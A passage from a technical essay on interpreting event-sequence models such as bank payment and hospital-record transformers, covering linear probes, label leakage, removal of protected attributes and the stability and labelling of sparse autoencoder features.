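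The shortcut also fails if the bank fine-tunes the network. Ostroukhov and colleagues found that updating 2–4% of the weights beat the frozen embedding on every task they compared. In credit scoring, it improved PR-AUC, a measure that emphasizes rare positives, by 10 to 20%. Fine-tuning changes the embedding, so the analyst must refit the salary probe on the version the bank deploys.

A low score is also hard to interpret. PRAGMA's 47.1% shortfall in detecting money laundering came from a linear model on frozen embeddings, so part of it may reflect information that the embeddings contain in a form a linear model can't use. The evidence is clearer for EventGPT, which receives four fixed account fields at the start of each history. Adding those fields again directly to the head's input raised ROC-AUC for one product from 0.754 to 0.821, so the network had not kept them in a linearly readable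 form. By contrast, adding five timing variables, such as the number of days since the last event, raised the four-product mean by at most 0.003. Removing the timing columns from the engineered variables lowers their score by 0.009, so timing matters for these predictions, and the embedding already contains most of the timing information.

EventGPT scores five kinds of future transaction without labels, with ROC-AUC from 0.79 to 0.92. These scores don't require a fitted probe, but interpreting them is still a problem. A head trained on labels clearly beat them on two of the five kinds, by 0.045 to 0.061, and performed mostly the same on the rest. A tree-based model trained on the engineered variables needed roughly 50 to 400 labeled positives to match the unlabeled scores.

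When Burakov removed the location pings from the data, the unlabeled scores fell to between 0.72 and 0.89, even though the embedding became better at predicting purchases. With the pings included, most days have a location event, so the next event for someone who rarely pays is probably another location event, which lowers the probability of every kind of payment. The score for a specific transaction therefore partly measured general activity. Multiplying the score by one plus the client's number of recent transactions restored the range to 0.79–0.93 without the pings.

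### A gain that came from the calendar

Burakov also fitted heads to predict churn, defined as a month without transactions from a client who had made some before. One variant of EventGPT was trained on windows cut from client histories at random points. Another was trained on "aligned" windows, which always start with the client's profile, followed by the time since the client's first event. The aligned variant scored 0.910 on churn, apparently a large improvement over the random variant's 0.830.

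The cause was missing data. The transaction table ends on December 31, 2022, but the evaluation included January 2023. No client has a recorded transaction that month, so 99.1% of its rows counted as churn, compared with 13–20% in other months. The time since a client's first event indicates the month, presumably because many histories begin when the dataset does. A head on the aligned embedding could therefore give a high churn score to any client whose date fell in January, regardless of their behavior.

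The size of the error follows from the definition of ROC-AUC, which compares each churned row with each row that didn't churn. January supplied 20,032 of the 55,920 churned rows in the test fold, or 36%, and almost none of the rows that didn't churn. The overall score is therefore about 0.36 times the score on January's churners plus 0.64 times the score on the rest. When Burakov dropped January from training and testing, aligned windows scored 0.932 and random ones 0.935. If both variants also scored about 0.93 on the other months in the original run, the score on January's churners must have been about 0.87 for the aligned variant and 0.64 for the random one, and that difference accounts for the whole gain.

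This is leakage, meaning that the input gives away the label in a way that would not hold in real use. It can also happen when a hospital record contains signs of a death that a model is supposed to predict. Testing on new clients did not prevent it, because their data covered the same January. Keeping the last month out of the head's training data would have prevented it, and so would checking a simple table of the churn rate by month. The aligned variant's improvement in predicting product purchases, from 0.774 to 0.787, remained.

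### What researchers can read from TabPFN

With real customers, nobody knows what a model ought to compute along the way. Gupta, Sethi and Kumar (2026), in *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*, avoided this by giving TabPFN v2, the tabular model, tables that they generated from simple formulas. In one experiment each row followed *z* = *a·b* + *c*, and in another *z* = *αx* + *βy* with varying coefficients. They then fitted probes layer by layer:

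| Quantity | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer *z* | Readable from layer 5 | The model's own output layer, applied early, gives the answer only around layer 8 |
| *a*, *b*, *c* and *a·b*, at the answer's position | Readable from layer 5 | None |
| *a·b*, from the whole row | Sharp rise at layer 6, drop at the last layer | Larger probes do worse |
| *α* and *β*, all tables merged into one | Sharp rise at layer 6, drop at the last layer | Larger probes do worse |
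| *α* and *β*, separate tables | Probe fails even on its training data | None |

Gupta and colleagues infer from the *a·b* result that TabPFN multiplies first and adds afterwards, but their probes can't establish this. In these tables *a·b* equals *z* − *c*, and both *z* and *c* were readable by layer 5, so a linear probe could get the product by subtraction. The result would look the same if the network had computed *z* another way. A formula such as *z* = *a·b·c* would be a better test, because there the product *a·b* is not a linear combination of the answer and an input.

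The paper acknowledges a similar problem with the coefficients. The merged table needed an extra column indicating which pair of coefficients applies, and the successful probe probably recognized the pair instead of decoding the numbers. The comparison with larger probes is also weak. A neural network can represent any linear function, so if it scores lower, it has probably overfitted. The lower score is consistent with a linear encoding, but an untrained network or random labels would have been a more informative control.

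Sharma, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Spectral Structures in Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, ran stronger controls and then tested whether the network uses what the probe finds. They studied seven networks, including TabPFN 2.5 and 3.0. Each table contained points from a sine wave, sin(2π*ft* + *φ*), with a random frequency *f* and phase *φ*. A linear probe on the final layer's average activation recovered the frequency with an *R*² of at least 0.95 in all seven, and 0.993 in TabPFN 2.5. One probe worked for all the tables, which the coefficient probes had failed to do, although the two studies also combined the activations differently.

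One of the seven networks was trained only on tables generated by decision trees, with no waves. The linear probe reached 0.951 on it, but only 0.089 on the same network with random weights. On another of the seven, the linear probe reached 0.998 with training and 0.18 without, but a small neural network still recovered the frequency from the random layers with an *R*² of at least 0.99. The random layers already contained the frequency information, and training made it linearly decodable. An analyst who used only the neural network probe would have credited the network with computation that the probe did.

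To test for use, Sharma and colleagues patched part of wave B's activation into the run on wave A and measured

causal effect = 1 − (distance from the patched prediction to B's) / (distance from A's prediction to B's),

with distances as mean squared errors. The result is 0 if the prediction stays where it was and 1 if it becomes B's. In the network trained on decision-tree tables, replacing the 16 directions (out of 192) that correlated best with frequency had an effect of 0.68. Sixteen random directions had an effect of 0.06, and the 16 with the lowest correlation 0.01. The 0.68 is an average over five training runs that varied a good deal, with a standard deviation of 0.23, but the gap is too wide to be chance.

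On eight pairs of real tables, 64 of TabPFN's 192 directions carried 85–95% of the achievable effect in seven pairs and 59% in the eighth, compared with 6–35% for random directions. Real tables have no known frequency, so the researchers chose the 64 directions by variance. This part of the study therefore identifies directions through which the table influences the prediction, but not what information those directions carry.

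A bank could copy the design by simulating customers and setting the interval between paydays itself. It should expect weaker results than for single waves, because a bank history combines several cycles, such as paydays, rent, weekly shopping and subscriptions. When Sharma and colleagues added two waves together, the probe's *R*² for their frequencies and strengths fell to 0.50 in one network, and in TabPFN the probe could not recover the strengths.

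### Concept directions in life2vec

Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2023) had already applied a linear probe to an early model of human behavior and tested whether the model used the probed property. In *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives*, they trained the transformer life2vec on Danish national registers of jobs, incomes, addresses and diagnoses from 2008 to 2015. They pretrained it on masked events, then fine-tuned it to predict whether a person would die within the following four years. The model summarizes each person as a vector of 280 numbers.

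To find a concept direction, Savcisens and colleagues found the plane that best separates the summaries of people with and without some attribute, such as employment. The direction perpendicular to that plane is the *w* of a linear probe. They then measured whether shifting summaries along *w* raised or lowered the predicted chance of death, and compared the result with shifts in random directions. Shifting towards a managerial job or a high income lowered the predicted chance of death, while shifting towards being male, being a skilled worker or having a mental diagnosis raised it.

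Being able to read sex from these summaries is unsurprising, because every life2vec input opens with tokens for the person's sex, birth date and origin (Denmark or elsewhere). The sensitivity is informative, since the model could have ignored those tokens, but it can't separate correlated attributes. If most skilled workers in the data are men, the "male" and "skilled worker" directions will partly coincide, so a shift along one is also a shift along the other. Random directions don't control for this overlap. The summaries also depend on the task, so a version of life2vec fine-tuned to predict something else would need new directions.

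With a linear head, the method reduces to the multiplication described above. Shifting along *w* has the same effect, *u·w*, for every customer, so the bank would not need repeated tests.

### Sex, age and ethnicity

Lenders have an obvious reason to probe for protected traits, but no one seems to have published a probe for sex, age or ethnicity in the embedding of a large payment model. Outsiders can't build one for EventGPT, because its public dataset has no labels for these traits, only anonymous codes.

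Raw purchase data contain information about customers' demographics. *Measuring risks inherent to our digital economies using Amazon purchase histories* (Berke, Pentland and colleagues, 2025) analyzes purchases and survey answers collected from 4,248 American customers. The researchers reduced each history to a list of yes-or-no entries, one for each of 1,619 product categories, without dates, prices or quantities. A standard classifier reached a ROC-AUC of 0.91 for identifying women, 0.87 for people aged 55 and older, 0.81 for Black customers and 0.76 for Asian customers. Among people who live alone and don't share their account, the ROC-AUC for women rose to 0.97. Some clues are obvious, especially since the researchers marked products whose titles contained "men" or "women", but others are less so, such as the association between buying pickles and being white.

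Any probe of a payment embedding needs a baseline, such as a prediction from merchant categories alone. If the probe predicts sex with a ROC-AUC of 0.85 and the baseline reaches 0.90, the embedding has lost information about sex, and the bank's older engineered variables may be the greater concern. Some companies extract such traits on purpose. *Fusing Multifaceted Transaction Data for User Modeling and Demographic Prediction* (2017) describes a network that predicts age, gender and marital status from bank transactions, for use in personalization and insurance. *From "Who Is This User?" to "What Does This Purchase Mean?"* (2026) describes a system that infers customer attributes from purchases for a bank's marketing, and acknowledges that this resembles an attribute-inference attack, in which someone deduces private facts from shared data.

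The closest direct measurements come from models that identify people by how they move, type or speak. In *Identity by Design, Demographics by Accident*, Khan, Nilackshan and colleagues (2026) probed the embeddings of eleven such models for gender. The best probe was right for 95% of people with one voice model, 78% with one eye-movement model, and between 50% and 70% with models of walking. For typing, the range was 61–69%, but some of these results are weaker than they look. On one typing dataset, with 60 men and 39 women, the best probes scored 67% and 69%, but always guessing "man" would score about 61% if the test set has the same mix.

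Probe accuracy depended heavily on how the model was trained. On the same eye-movement recordings, probes found gender with 78% accuracy in a model trained to represent recordings of the same person similarly, and with 58% accuracy in a model trained to pick the person from a fixed list. Teads also trains its browsing model to match pieces of one person's history, and Ant does the same with its payment model. Sex and ethnicity seldom change within a person's history, so they help with matching. These models therefore probably encode them more strongly than next-event models do, though nobody appears to have tested this.

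Khan and colleagues also tried to remove gender from the embeddings. This worked almost perfectly for one voice model. Probe accuracy fell from 86% to 52%, while the model's error rate in verifying identity rose only from 0.90% to 0.97%. For a model of typing and phone movement, however, one removal method raised that error rate from 12% to 45%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

When default rates differ by sex, a lender's default label reveals something about a customer's sex. If 8% of men and 3% of women default, for example, someone who knew only who had defaulted could guess a customer's sex with a ROC-AUC of 0.5 + (0.08 − 0.03)/2 = 0.525, using a formula from *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026). A probe that reaches 0.80 would therefore show that the embedding contains far more information about sex than the default label does. A score below 0.525 wouldn't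 rule out extra information.

Suppose the bank now wants to remove everything about sex that a linear probe could find among customers with the same outcome. Men and women who default must then have the same average embedding, *m*₁, and men and women who repay must share another, *m*₀. Since 8% of men and 3% of women default, the average embedding is 0.08*m*₁ + 0.92*m*₀ for all men and 0.03*m*₁ + 0.97*m*₀ for all women, a difference of 0.05(*m*₁ − *m*₀). A linear probe for sex fitted on all customers drops to chance only if *m*₁ = *m*₀, and then no linear head can predict default. He et al. prove more generally that whenever the trait and the outcome are associated, a bank can't reduce both probes to chance and keep a useful linear head.

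LEACE, a standard removal method, equalizes the average embeddings of those with and without the private attribute across all customers. On the data used to fit LEACE, a fully fitted linear probe then scores exactly 0.5 by construction, so that score is not evidence that the removal worked. He et al. applied LEACE to embeddings of chest X-rays, where the permitted task was a lung diagnosis and the private attribute was the presence of a chest tube. Across all patients, a probe predicted the tube less well than a guess from the diagnosis alone, a result that would pass many audits. But the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

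## Sparse autoencoders on event sequences

A probe can only find a property that someone has thought to label. If a bank's model relies on a property no analyst has considered, such as a customer's habit of buying lottery tickets just before payday, nobody will fit a probe for it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels, because it learns its dictionary from the model's activations alone.

### Learning a dictionary

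Researchers usually give the dictionary more entries than the activation has dimensions. They do this because of the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network can represent more properties than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. This works as long as few of the properties are present at once. An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions.

The encoder turns an activation *h* into one value for each dictionary entry,

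*f* = ReLU(*W*(*h* − *b*) + *c*),

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and training sets *W*, *b* and *c*. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from these values:

*ĥ* = *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Training lowers the reconstruction error |*h* − *ĥ*|². Without another constraint, the SAE could use every entry for every activation, and its code would be no easier to read than *h*. One remedy is an L1 penalty, which adds λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …) to the loss. Another is TopK, which keeps the *K* largest values and sets the rest to zero.

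The L1 penalty has the side effect of shrinking coefficients. Suppose an activation has strength *a* along a single entry of length one, and the autoencoder gives that entry the coefficient *f*. The loss is then (*a* − *f*)² + λ*f*, and setting its derivative to zero gives *f* = *a* − λ/2. Every coefficient is therefore too small by λ/2, and any strength below λ/2 becomes zero. TopK avoids this shrinkage, but it allows as many entries for a routine coffee purchase as for a suspicious one. A variant called BatchTopK sets only the average number of entries per activation, so the number can vary between activations.

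As an example, suppose that payment 5 on the invented card, the €899 purchase, has the activation *h* = (2.0, 1.5, 0.4). An SAE with *b* = *c* = 0 has learned four entries, and its encoder measures how far *h* points along each. With *K* = 2, the result is:

| Entry | Direction *d* | *d·h* | Value after TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online payment | (1, 0, 0) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Minutes after another payment | (0, 1, 0) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
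| Amount above the customer's usual | (0, 0, 1) | 0.4 | 0 |
| Small payment in person | (−0.6, 0, −0.8) | −1.52 | 0 |

The reconstruction is (2.0, 1.5, 0). Its squared error is 0.4² = 0.16, only 2.5% of the activation's squared length of 6.41, but the reconstruction omits the amount. A payment with 0.1 in place of 0.4 would get the same code. An L1 penalty with λ = 1 would also remove the amount, and would shrink the other two values to 1.5 and 1.0.

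Researchers measure the overall quality of the reconstruction by its explained variance,

EV = 1 − (average of |*h* − *ĥ*|²) / (average of |*h* − *h̄*|²),

where *h̄* is the mean activation. They also count dead entries, which never become active on any input. A dead entry gets no training signal, so it tends to stay dead unless the researchers restart it from a badly reconstructed activation or add a loss term that makes dead entries fit the remaining error.

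### From single codes to clinical patterns

*Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath, 2026) is the most complete study of an SAE on event data. It uses hospital records to examine FlatASCEND, a next-event transformer with 14.5 million parameters. Each event, such as a drug, a diagnosis, or a laboratory test, is one token. A laboratory test's token also includes which fifth of the value range the result fell into. The vocabulary has only 220 to 239 tokens, depending on the dataset.

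They trained a separate TopK SAE at each of ten points between the model's input and its output. For each event, each SAE expanded 384 numbers into 3,072 entries and kept 16. The main datasets were INSPECT, with 19,000 mostly outpatient histories, and MIMIC-IV, with 425,000 hospital admissions.

The explained variance was almost exactly 1 at the input, which is easy to reconstruct because a dictionary of 3,072 entries has room for every token in the vocabulary. At layer 6 it was 0.848 on INSPECT and 0.895 on MIMIC-IV. In the layer-by-layer figures from Sainsbury and colleagues, it then partly recovers on INSPECT but keeps falling on MIMIC-IV, to 0.884 at the last layer. Their paper nevertheless describes a U-shaped curve in both datasets, with the low point at layer 6.

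What the SAE features respond to also changes with depth. On INSPECT, the counts were:

| | Layer 0 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features that fire on a single token type | 45.7% | 0.5% |
| Average number of token types per SAE feature | 2.9 | 29.9 |
| SAE features confined to one clinical category | 85.3% | 4.4% |

In layer 6, 92.2% of SAE features get more than half of their activations from one category, such as laboratory tests or drugs, so the features are not arbitrary mixtures. But the categories are so broad that a feature responding to thirty unrelated laboratory results would also meet this threshold. Attention copies information from earlier events into later positions even in an untrained network, so some of the spread in a feature's activations would probably appear without any learning. Repeating the count on a network with random weights would show how much.

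Individual examples are more persuasive. One layer-6 SAE feature on MIMIC-IV fires most often on very high results for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. It also fires on high white-cell counts and electrolyte replacement, and it predicted death better than any other single SAE feature. Another feature fires on benzodiazepines, opioids and propofol, which doctors combine to sedate patients on ventilators. No token in the vocabulary stands for "sedated on a ventilator", so the feature represents a treatment pattern that spans several drugs.

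These results also call for caution because the researchers picked examples that were concentrated in one category. The troponin result accounts for only 30% of its SAE feature's activations, so "high troponin" is an incomplete name for the feature. A fraud team could make the same mistake by labeling an SAE feature "card testing" because its strongest activations are one-euro charges, when most of its activity comes from something else.

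### Full stays and the first 48 hours

Sainsbury and colleagues then tested whether the SAE code helps to predict death. They averaged each patient's SAE features over all events and fitted a logistic regression, then did the same with the dense representation, meaning the model's original activations. Plain token counts served as a baseline. The ROC-AUC depended heavily on how much of the record they included:

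| Dataset | Events included | SAE | Dense | Token counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV | Full stay | 0.997 | 0.975 | 0.945 |
| MIMIC-IV | First 48 hours | 0.836 | 0.914 | 0.864 |
| eICU (208 hospitals) | Full stay | 0.998 | 0.967 | 0.855 |
| eICU | First 48 hours | 0.871 | 0.880 | 0.827 |
| INSPECT | Full history | 0.929 | 0.811 | 0.767 |
| INSPECT | First year, deaths within three years | 0.697 | 0.800 | 0.785 |

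On complete records, the SAE did better in every comparison. But the last hours of a fatal stay contain orders for comfort care and the withdrawal of treatment, which reveal the outcome. When the records ended early enough to exclude such events, the SAE's advantage disappeared in all three datasets. On MIMIC-IV it did worse than counting tokens, which requires no neural network. The eICU gap of 0.009 is too small to matter, and the last INSPECT comparison is based on 41 deaths.

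The full-stay results may have an even simpler leak. Sainsbury and colleagues removed the token that records a death from the token counts, but they describe no such step for the other two inputs, which they computed from the whole sequence. If the token stayed in, a single SAE feature that fires on it would be nearly enough to predict death, while averaging the dense activations over hundreds of events would dilute that signal. This would explain both the near-perfect scores and the SAE's lead.

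Sparse codes are good at isolating rare, distinctive events, and information that leaks the outcome often takes that form. A bank's record of a customer who was defrauded may include the blocked card, refund and replacement that followed, and a record of a default may include collection fees. An SAE trained on such histories would probably have clear dictionary entries for these events. A prediction head that used those entries would look very accurate when tested on complete histories, but less so on live payments, which the bank has to score before any of these events has happened.

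### Amounts and time gaps

The same study found that the SAE code predicted the length of a hospital stay much less accurately than the dense representation on INSPECT. Ridge regression reached an *R*² of 0.133 on the SAE code and 0.673 on the dense representation. On the two intensive-care datasets, the SAE code was behind by only about 0.025.

Sainsbury and colleagues suggest that TopK keeps the few large values that mark discrete events and discards many small ones that together encode a quantity. In the toy example, a model might represent "online payment" strongly and the exact amount weakly, as a small adjustment in one or more directions. TopK would then keep the value for "online payment" and discard the adjustment.

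If the cutoff were the whole explanation, keeping more entries should help. When the researchers tried this, *R*² fell from 0.133 with *K* = 16 to 0.069 with 64 and −0.152 with 128, while the prediction of death on full histories improved. They take this as evidence that sparse codes favor discrete events for some deeper reason than the cutoff. But the negative value suggests a more ordinary problem, overfitting. Lost information alone can't push *R*² below zero, because a regression with uninformative inputs can still predict the average, whereas an overfitted regression with 3,072 inputs can do worse. Overfitting would also explain why the result got worse as more of the inputs became active.

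A bank could separate the two causes by predicting the logarithm of the amount separately from the activation *h*, the code *f*, and the reconstruction *ĥ*. This needs no extra labeling, since the amount is already in the record. A drop in accuracy from *h* to *ĥ* means that the SAE has lost information, because both have 384 numbers. A drop from *ĥ* to *f* must come from the fitting, because *ĥ* is a linear function of *f*, so any linear prediction from *ĥ* can also be made from *f*. The same test works for time gaps.

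An SAE with high explained variance still needs this check. If the amount accounts for 3% of the variance in the activations, an SAE with an explained variance of 0.95 could lose it entirely. This matters for payments, where €1 and €899 at the same shop can have opposite meanings. A sparse code can preserve such quantities, because each *f* is a number that can grow with the amount. But the reconstruction loss gives a lender's most important variable no priority over other variation of the same size.

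### A different dictionary each time

SAE training starts from random weights, so different random seeds produce different dictionaries. Sainsbury and colleagues trained three SAEs on the same INSPECT activations and paired up their entries. They counted an entry as recurring if its direction had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with its partners, an angle of less than about 45 degrees. By this standard, 42.3% of entries recurred at the input, 24.1% at layer 3 and 21.0% at layer 6. Entries recurred about half as often at layers 3 and 6, where they respond to clinical patterns, as at the input, where they only detect tokens.

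SAE features also vary across seeds in language models. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that only 30% of features recurred across seeds in a dictionary of 131,000 entries for Llama 3 8B, and that TopK dictionaries depended more on the seed than those trained with an L1 penalty. Sainsbury and colleagues attribute their lower figure of 21% to FlatASCEND's smaller size and vocabulary, but the two studies differ in so many ways that the gap is weak evidence about clinical events themselves.

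The amount of training data is another likely cause. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on smaller samples of a language model's activations with one trained on 500 million activations. For one TopK-type SAE on Gemma 2 2B, 2% of dictionary entries closely matched after 5 million activations, 17% after 25 million and 29% after 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to its final quality at the small sample sizes, so a developer who watches only reconstruction error could stop training long before the dictionary has stabilized.

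The INSPECT dictionaries were trained on little data by these standards. Training ran for 10,000 steps of 16 patients each, or about eight passes over the same 19,000 people. A bank with billions of payments could do much better. However, Ghosh and colleagues prove that more data guarantees the same dictionary only if the activations have a single best decomposition, and nobody knows whether activations from payment histories do.

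In an audit, an SAE feature is therefore a finding about one dictionary. If a bank tells its regulator that entry 2187 detects gambling, it has to keep that exact SAE, because a second team that trains its own may find no equivalent entry.

### Known and unknown concepts

The prediction results on hospital records resemble earlier findings in language models. Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes on SAE features with probes on the original activations across 113 yes-or-no properties. For each property, they used validation data to choose among five standard methods, then repeated the process with SAE probes added to the options. They ended up choosing the SAE probe for 14 properties, and the average test score fell slightly. SAEs didn't help when training examples were scarce, when one class was rare or when many labels were wrong. On altered inputs, SAE probes often did worse than ordinary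 logistic regression.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, accept these results but dispute the conclusion that SAEs are useless. A reconstruction contains less information than the original activation, so a probe for a known concept does better on the original, as expected. In their view, SAEs are for cases where nobody can name the concept in advance. In one of their examples, an SAE supplies candidate concepts for what makes readers click on a headline, and a researcher can then test them.

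For a bank, a probe is the better tool for checking whether the model encodes a regular salary, and a dictionary is better for finding out what else the model has learned. The hospital study is consistent with this. Its dictionary did poorly at predicting death, a known outcome, but it found the sedation pattern, which an analyst might not have thought to look for.

Instability weakens the case for using SAEs for discovery, but they can still suggest features to investigate. Researchers can check each candidate with a probe, new labels or an intervention, and a confirmed finding stands even if the next SAE doesn't reproduce the feature that suggested it. The full list of features is much less reliable as evidence that a model doesn't represent something. If no feature resembles "lives in a poor neighborhood", a bank can't conclude that its model ignores neighborhoods, because an SAE trained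 with another seed might have found such a feature.

Another objection is that training may do little to shape the dictionary. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares ordinary SAEs with versions whose directions start out random and can barely move during training. It reports that the barely trainable versions closely matched fully trained SAEs on reconstruction, and that completely frozen versions came within 3–8% when a probe used the five best entries. Good scores on these measures are therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the concepts a model uses. Any SAE on event data should have to beat a random dictionary of the same width and sparsity.

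### Heart recordings

Duan and Qiu (2026), in *ECG-InterpBench*, ran that comparison on sensor data, using six foundation models for electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. An SAE's results depend on its width and sparsity, so they used the same settings for every model: five depths, five dictionary widths and three seeds, or 450 SAEs in all. For each of 49 clinical measurements, such as heart rate or the duration of a particular wave, they chose the best single SAE feature on training data, then measured how strongly it correlated with the measurement in other patients.

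Faithful reconstruction did not guarantee readable entries. HuBERT-ECG had the highest explained variance, 0.985, but ranked fifth of six models on correlation with clinical measurements, where ECG-JEPA ranked first. The same two models led when the analysis was repeated on 100,000 recordings from another hospital dataset.

Wider dictionaries brought little benefit. Expanding the dictionary from 768 to 24,576 entries, with 96 active on average, raised the share of dead entries from 2% to 60% and lowered explained variance from 0.968 to 0.948. A bank that trains a very large dictionary may therefore find that most of its entries go unused.

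At a width of 6,144, Duan and Qiu compared several ways of reading the measurements. The ranges below cover the six models:

| Input | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| All dense dimensions | 0.65–0.77 |
| All SAE features | 0.54–0.68 |
| Best single dense dimension | 0.30–0.42 |
| Best single SAE feature | 0.27–0.34 |
| Best single entry of a random dictionary | 0.19–0.29 |

The trained SAE outperformed the random dictionary in every model, so it had learned something. But it did worse than the best single dense dimension in every model, which is a problem for the usual reason for training an SAE, that single dimensions are supposed to mix unrelated properties. The SAE did have an advantage in an intervention test. When both methods shifted a measurement by the same amount, SAE features disturbed unrelated measurements less in all five models that qualified for the test, though on only 5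 to 15 measurements each.

*CADENCE* (2026), unrelated to Slope's cash-flow forecaster of the same name, reports the opposite result on CSFM, one of the same six models. Duan, Naik and colleagues trained an SAE with 8,192 features on 9 million short ECG segments. The best single SAE feature identified diagnoses with an average ROC-AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.78 for the best single dense dimension. Probes using all features or dimensions reached 0.946 for the SAE and 0.929 for the dense representation.

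The two studies may disagree partly because *CADENCE* mostly tests diagnoses, which are present or absent, while *ECG-InterpBench* mostly tests measurements on a scale. That would fit the pattern in the hospital records. But the full probes in *CADENCE* also use each entry's maximum over the recording for the SAE and the average for the dense representation. An abnormal heartbeat that lasts a fraction of a second still shows up in the maximum but nearly disappears in an average of 1,200 pieces. The gain of 0.017 therefore can't be credited to sparsity until someone summarizes both representations the same way.

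The same choice between averaging and taking the maximum will come up with payments. Averaging over a history of 250 events divides the signal from a single one-euro test charge by 250. Taking the maximum preserves that signal but doesn't distinguish one such charge from twenty.

Duan and Qiu also measured how much the dictionaries changed from seed to seed. In their repeat on 100,000 recordings, matched entries from different seeds had an average cosine similarity of only 0.29 to 0.38, but the subspaces spanned by the most active entries overlapped by 0.70 to 0.78. Two SAEs can apparently cover much the same part of the activation space and divide it into different entries. For a bank, a claim about a group of related entries is therefore likely to hold up better when the SAE is retrained than a claim about a single entry.

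### Purchases and phones

There is a specific reason to expect SAEs to work on behavioral data. *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes* (Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon, starts from the idea that people shop in several modes. Someone might make 70% of their purchases as a dog owner and 30% as a new parent. If their embedding is the average of their purchase vectors, its expected value is 0.7 times the average dog-owner purchase vector plus 0.3 times the average new-parent purchase vector. An SAE is designed to recover this kind of weighted sum. A transformer does more than average its input vectors, so for transformers the argument is only a plausible guess.

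Kozaczuk and colleagues tested the guess on 100,000 synthetic customers. They defined 75 modes, gave each customer two to six of them, and had a language model write the purchase histories. They then trained a transformer on the histories and an SAE on its embeddings. The SAE recovered 73 of the 75 modes (97%), while independent component analysis, an older method, recovered 59% and a code based on clusters of customers recovered 52%. The SAE's estimates of how much each mode contributed were less accurate. Their similarity to the true weights was 0.58, while the best linear method could reach 0.78. The test also favors the SAE, because the researchers built the customers as sparse mixtures.

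The SAE's lead was smaller on real data. The researchers used 1.8 million purchases by 5,027 American consumers, with embeddings from a compressed table of purchase counts rather than a transformer. Ranking customers by SAE features related to having a baby or moving house gave an average ROC-AUC of 0.715, compared with 0.713 for independent component analysis. The SAE was better at the top of the ranking, where the share of correct customers was 5.3 times the base rate, compared with 4.75 times for independent component analysis. On film ratings, where the embeddings came from transformers, the SAE and the clusters ranked people about equally well, but the SAE gave a score to 98% of the right people and the clusters to 81–85%.

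A dictionary can also fill with entries that describe individuals. In *From Packets to Patterns*, Mahmood, El-Shahawy and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE with 512 entries on a small transformer that processed the hourly phone traffic of 25 students. They kept an entry only if its 50 strongest activations came from at least 40% of the participants, and only 70 entries passed. This is unsurprising with so few people, but a bank should run the same check. An auditor learns little about the model's general behavior from an entry that fires for one unusual customer, and the entry may expose that customer's habits.

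As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a sparse autoencoder trained on a payment model. The nearest work in finance, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mambas Selective Gate in Financial Markets* (2026), applies one to a model of market data. Outside finance, *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models* (2025) applies them to models that predict a user's next item.

A first attempt could use public materials, since Burakov released EventGPT's code and trained weights and anyone can download the bank histories separately. EventGPT's hidden state has 384 numbers, as many as FlatASCEND's. The two years of bank histories contain about 105 million events, twice the amount with which Ghosh and colleagues found that 29% of dictionary entries closely matched their reference. A dictionary trained on EventGPT might therefore be at least as stable as the clinical one, but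 outsiders would struggle to interpret it because the bank's codes are anonymous.

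## Naming features when there is no text

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces numbered features without labels, so somebody has to work out what feature 2187 represents. For language models, another language model usually does this work. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) describes the standard procedure. A program collects passages on which a feature is active, and a language model reads them and writes a description, such as "harmful requests". A second language model then uses only that description to predict where the feature will be active in new passages. More accurate predictions give the description a higher score.

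The score can miss labels that are too broad. The label "harmful requests" implies that the feature is active only on harmful requests and on all of them, but the usual test checks only the first claim well. To check the second, Tian and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini fifteen passages that activate a feature, asked it for ten similar ones, and counted how many of those also activated the feature. The features came from an SAE dictionary of about a million entries for the language model Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features with near-perfect label scores, 82 were active on no more than half of the new passages, and 23 on no more than a fifth. Human raters found 79% of the passages that didn't activate the feature indistinguishable from the originals, so poor imitations were not the main cause.

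Pressure for sparsity is one known reason a feature can miss cases that its label covers. A feature for mathematics can stay inactive on algebra because a narrower feature already covers algebra. Similarly, a "gambling" feature in a bank's model might miss online casinos, and an auditor who relied on the label would overlook the customers who use them.

This procedure needs passages that a language model can read. In EventGPT, the strongest examples of a feature would be rows of codes. Decoding them helps, but the relevant context may be far from the activation. Tian and colleagues could cut each example to ten tokens on either side of the activation, whereas a feature for regular salaries depends on an event a month earlier, perhaps a hundred payments back. New cases to test a feature are also harder to write. A language model can easily write ten sentences about watermelons, but it would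 need to know the bank's codes and customers to write ten plausible account histories.

### Matching features to a catalogue

Films and songs have genres, which can serve as ready-made names. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models*, researchers at the Russian bank Sber trained GPTRec, a small next-item transformer, on film histories from the MovieLens dataset. The model saw each film only as an identification number. They then trained an SAE with 2,048 entries on the output of the first of its three layers. For each genre, they looked for the SAE feature whose activation correlated best with whether a film belongs to that genre. Some of the results were:

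| Genre | Correlation | ROC-AUC | Share of the genre on which the feature is active | Genre's share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horror | 0.71 | 0.92 | 89% | 7% |
| Sci-Fi | 0.64 | 0.91 | 87% | 18% |
| Documentary | 0.38 | 0.70 | 39% | 1% |
| Drama | 0.32 | 0.66 | 37% | 47% |
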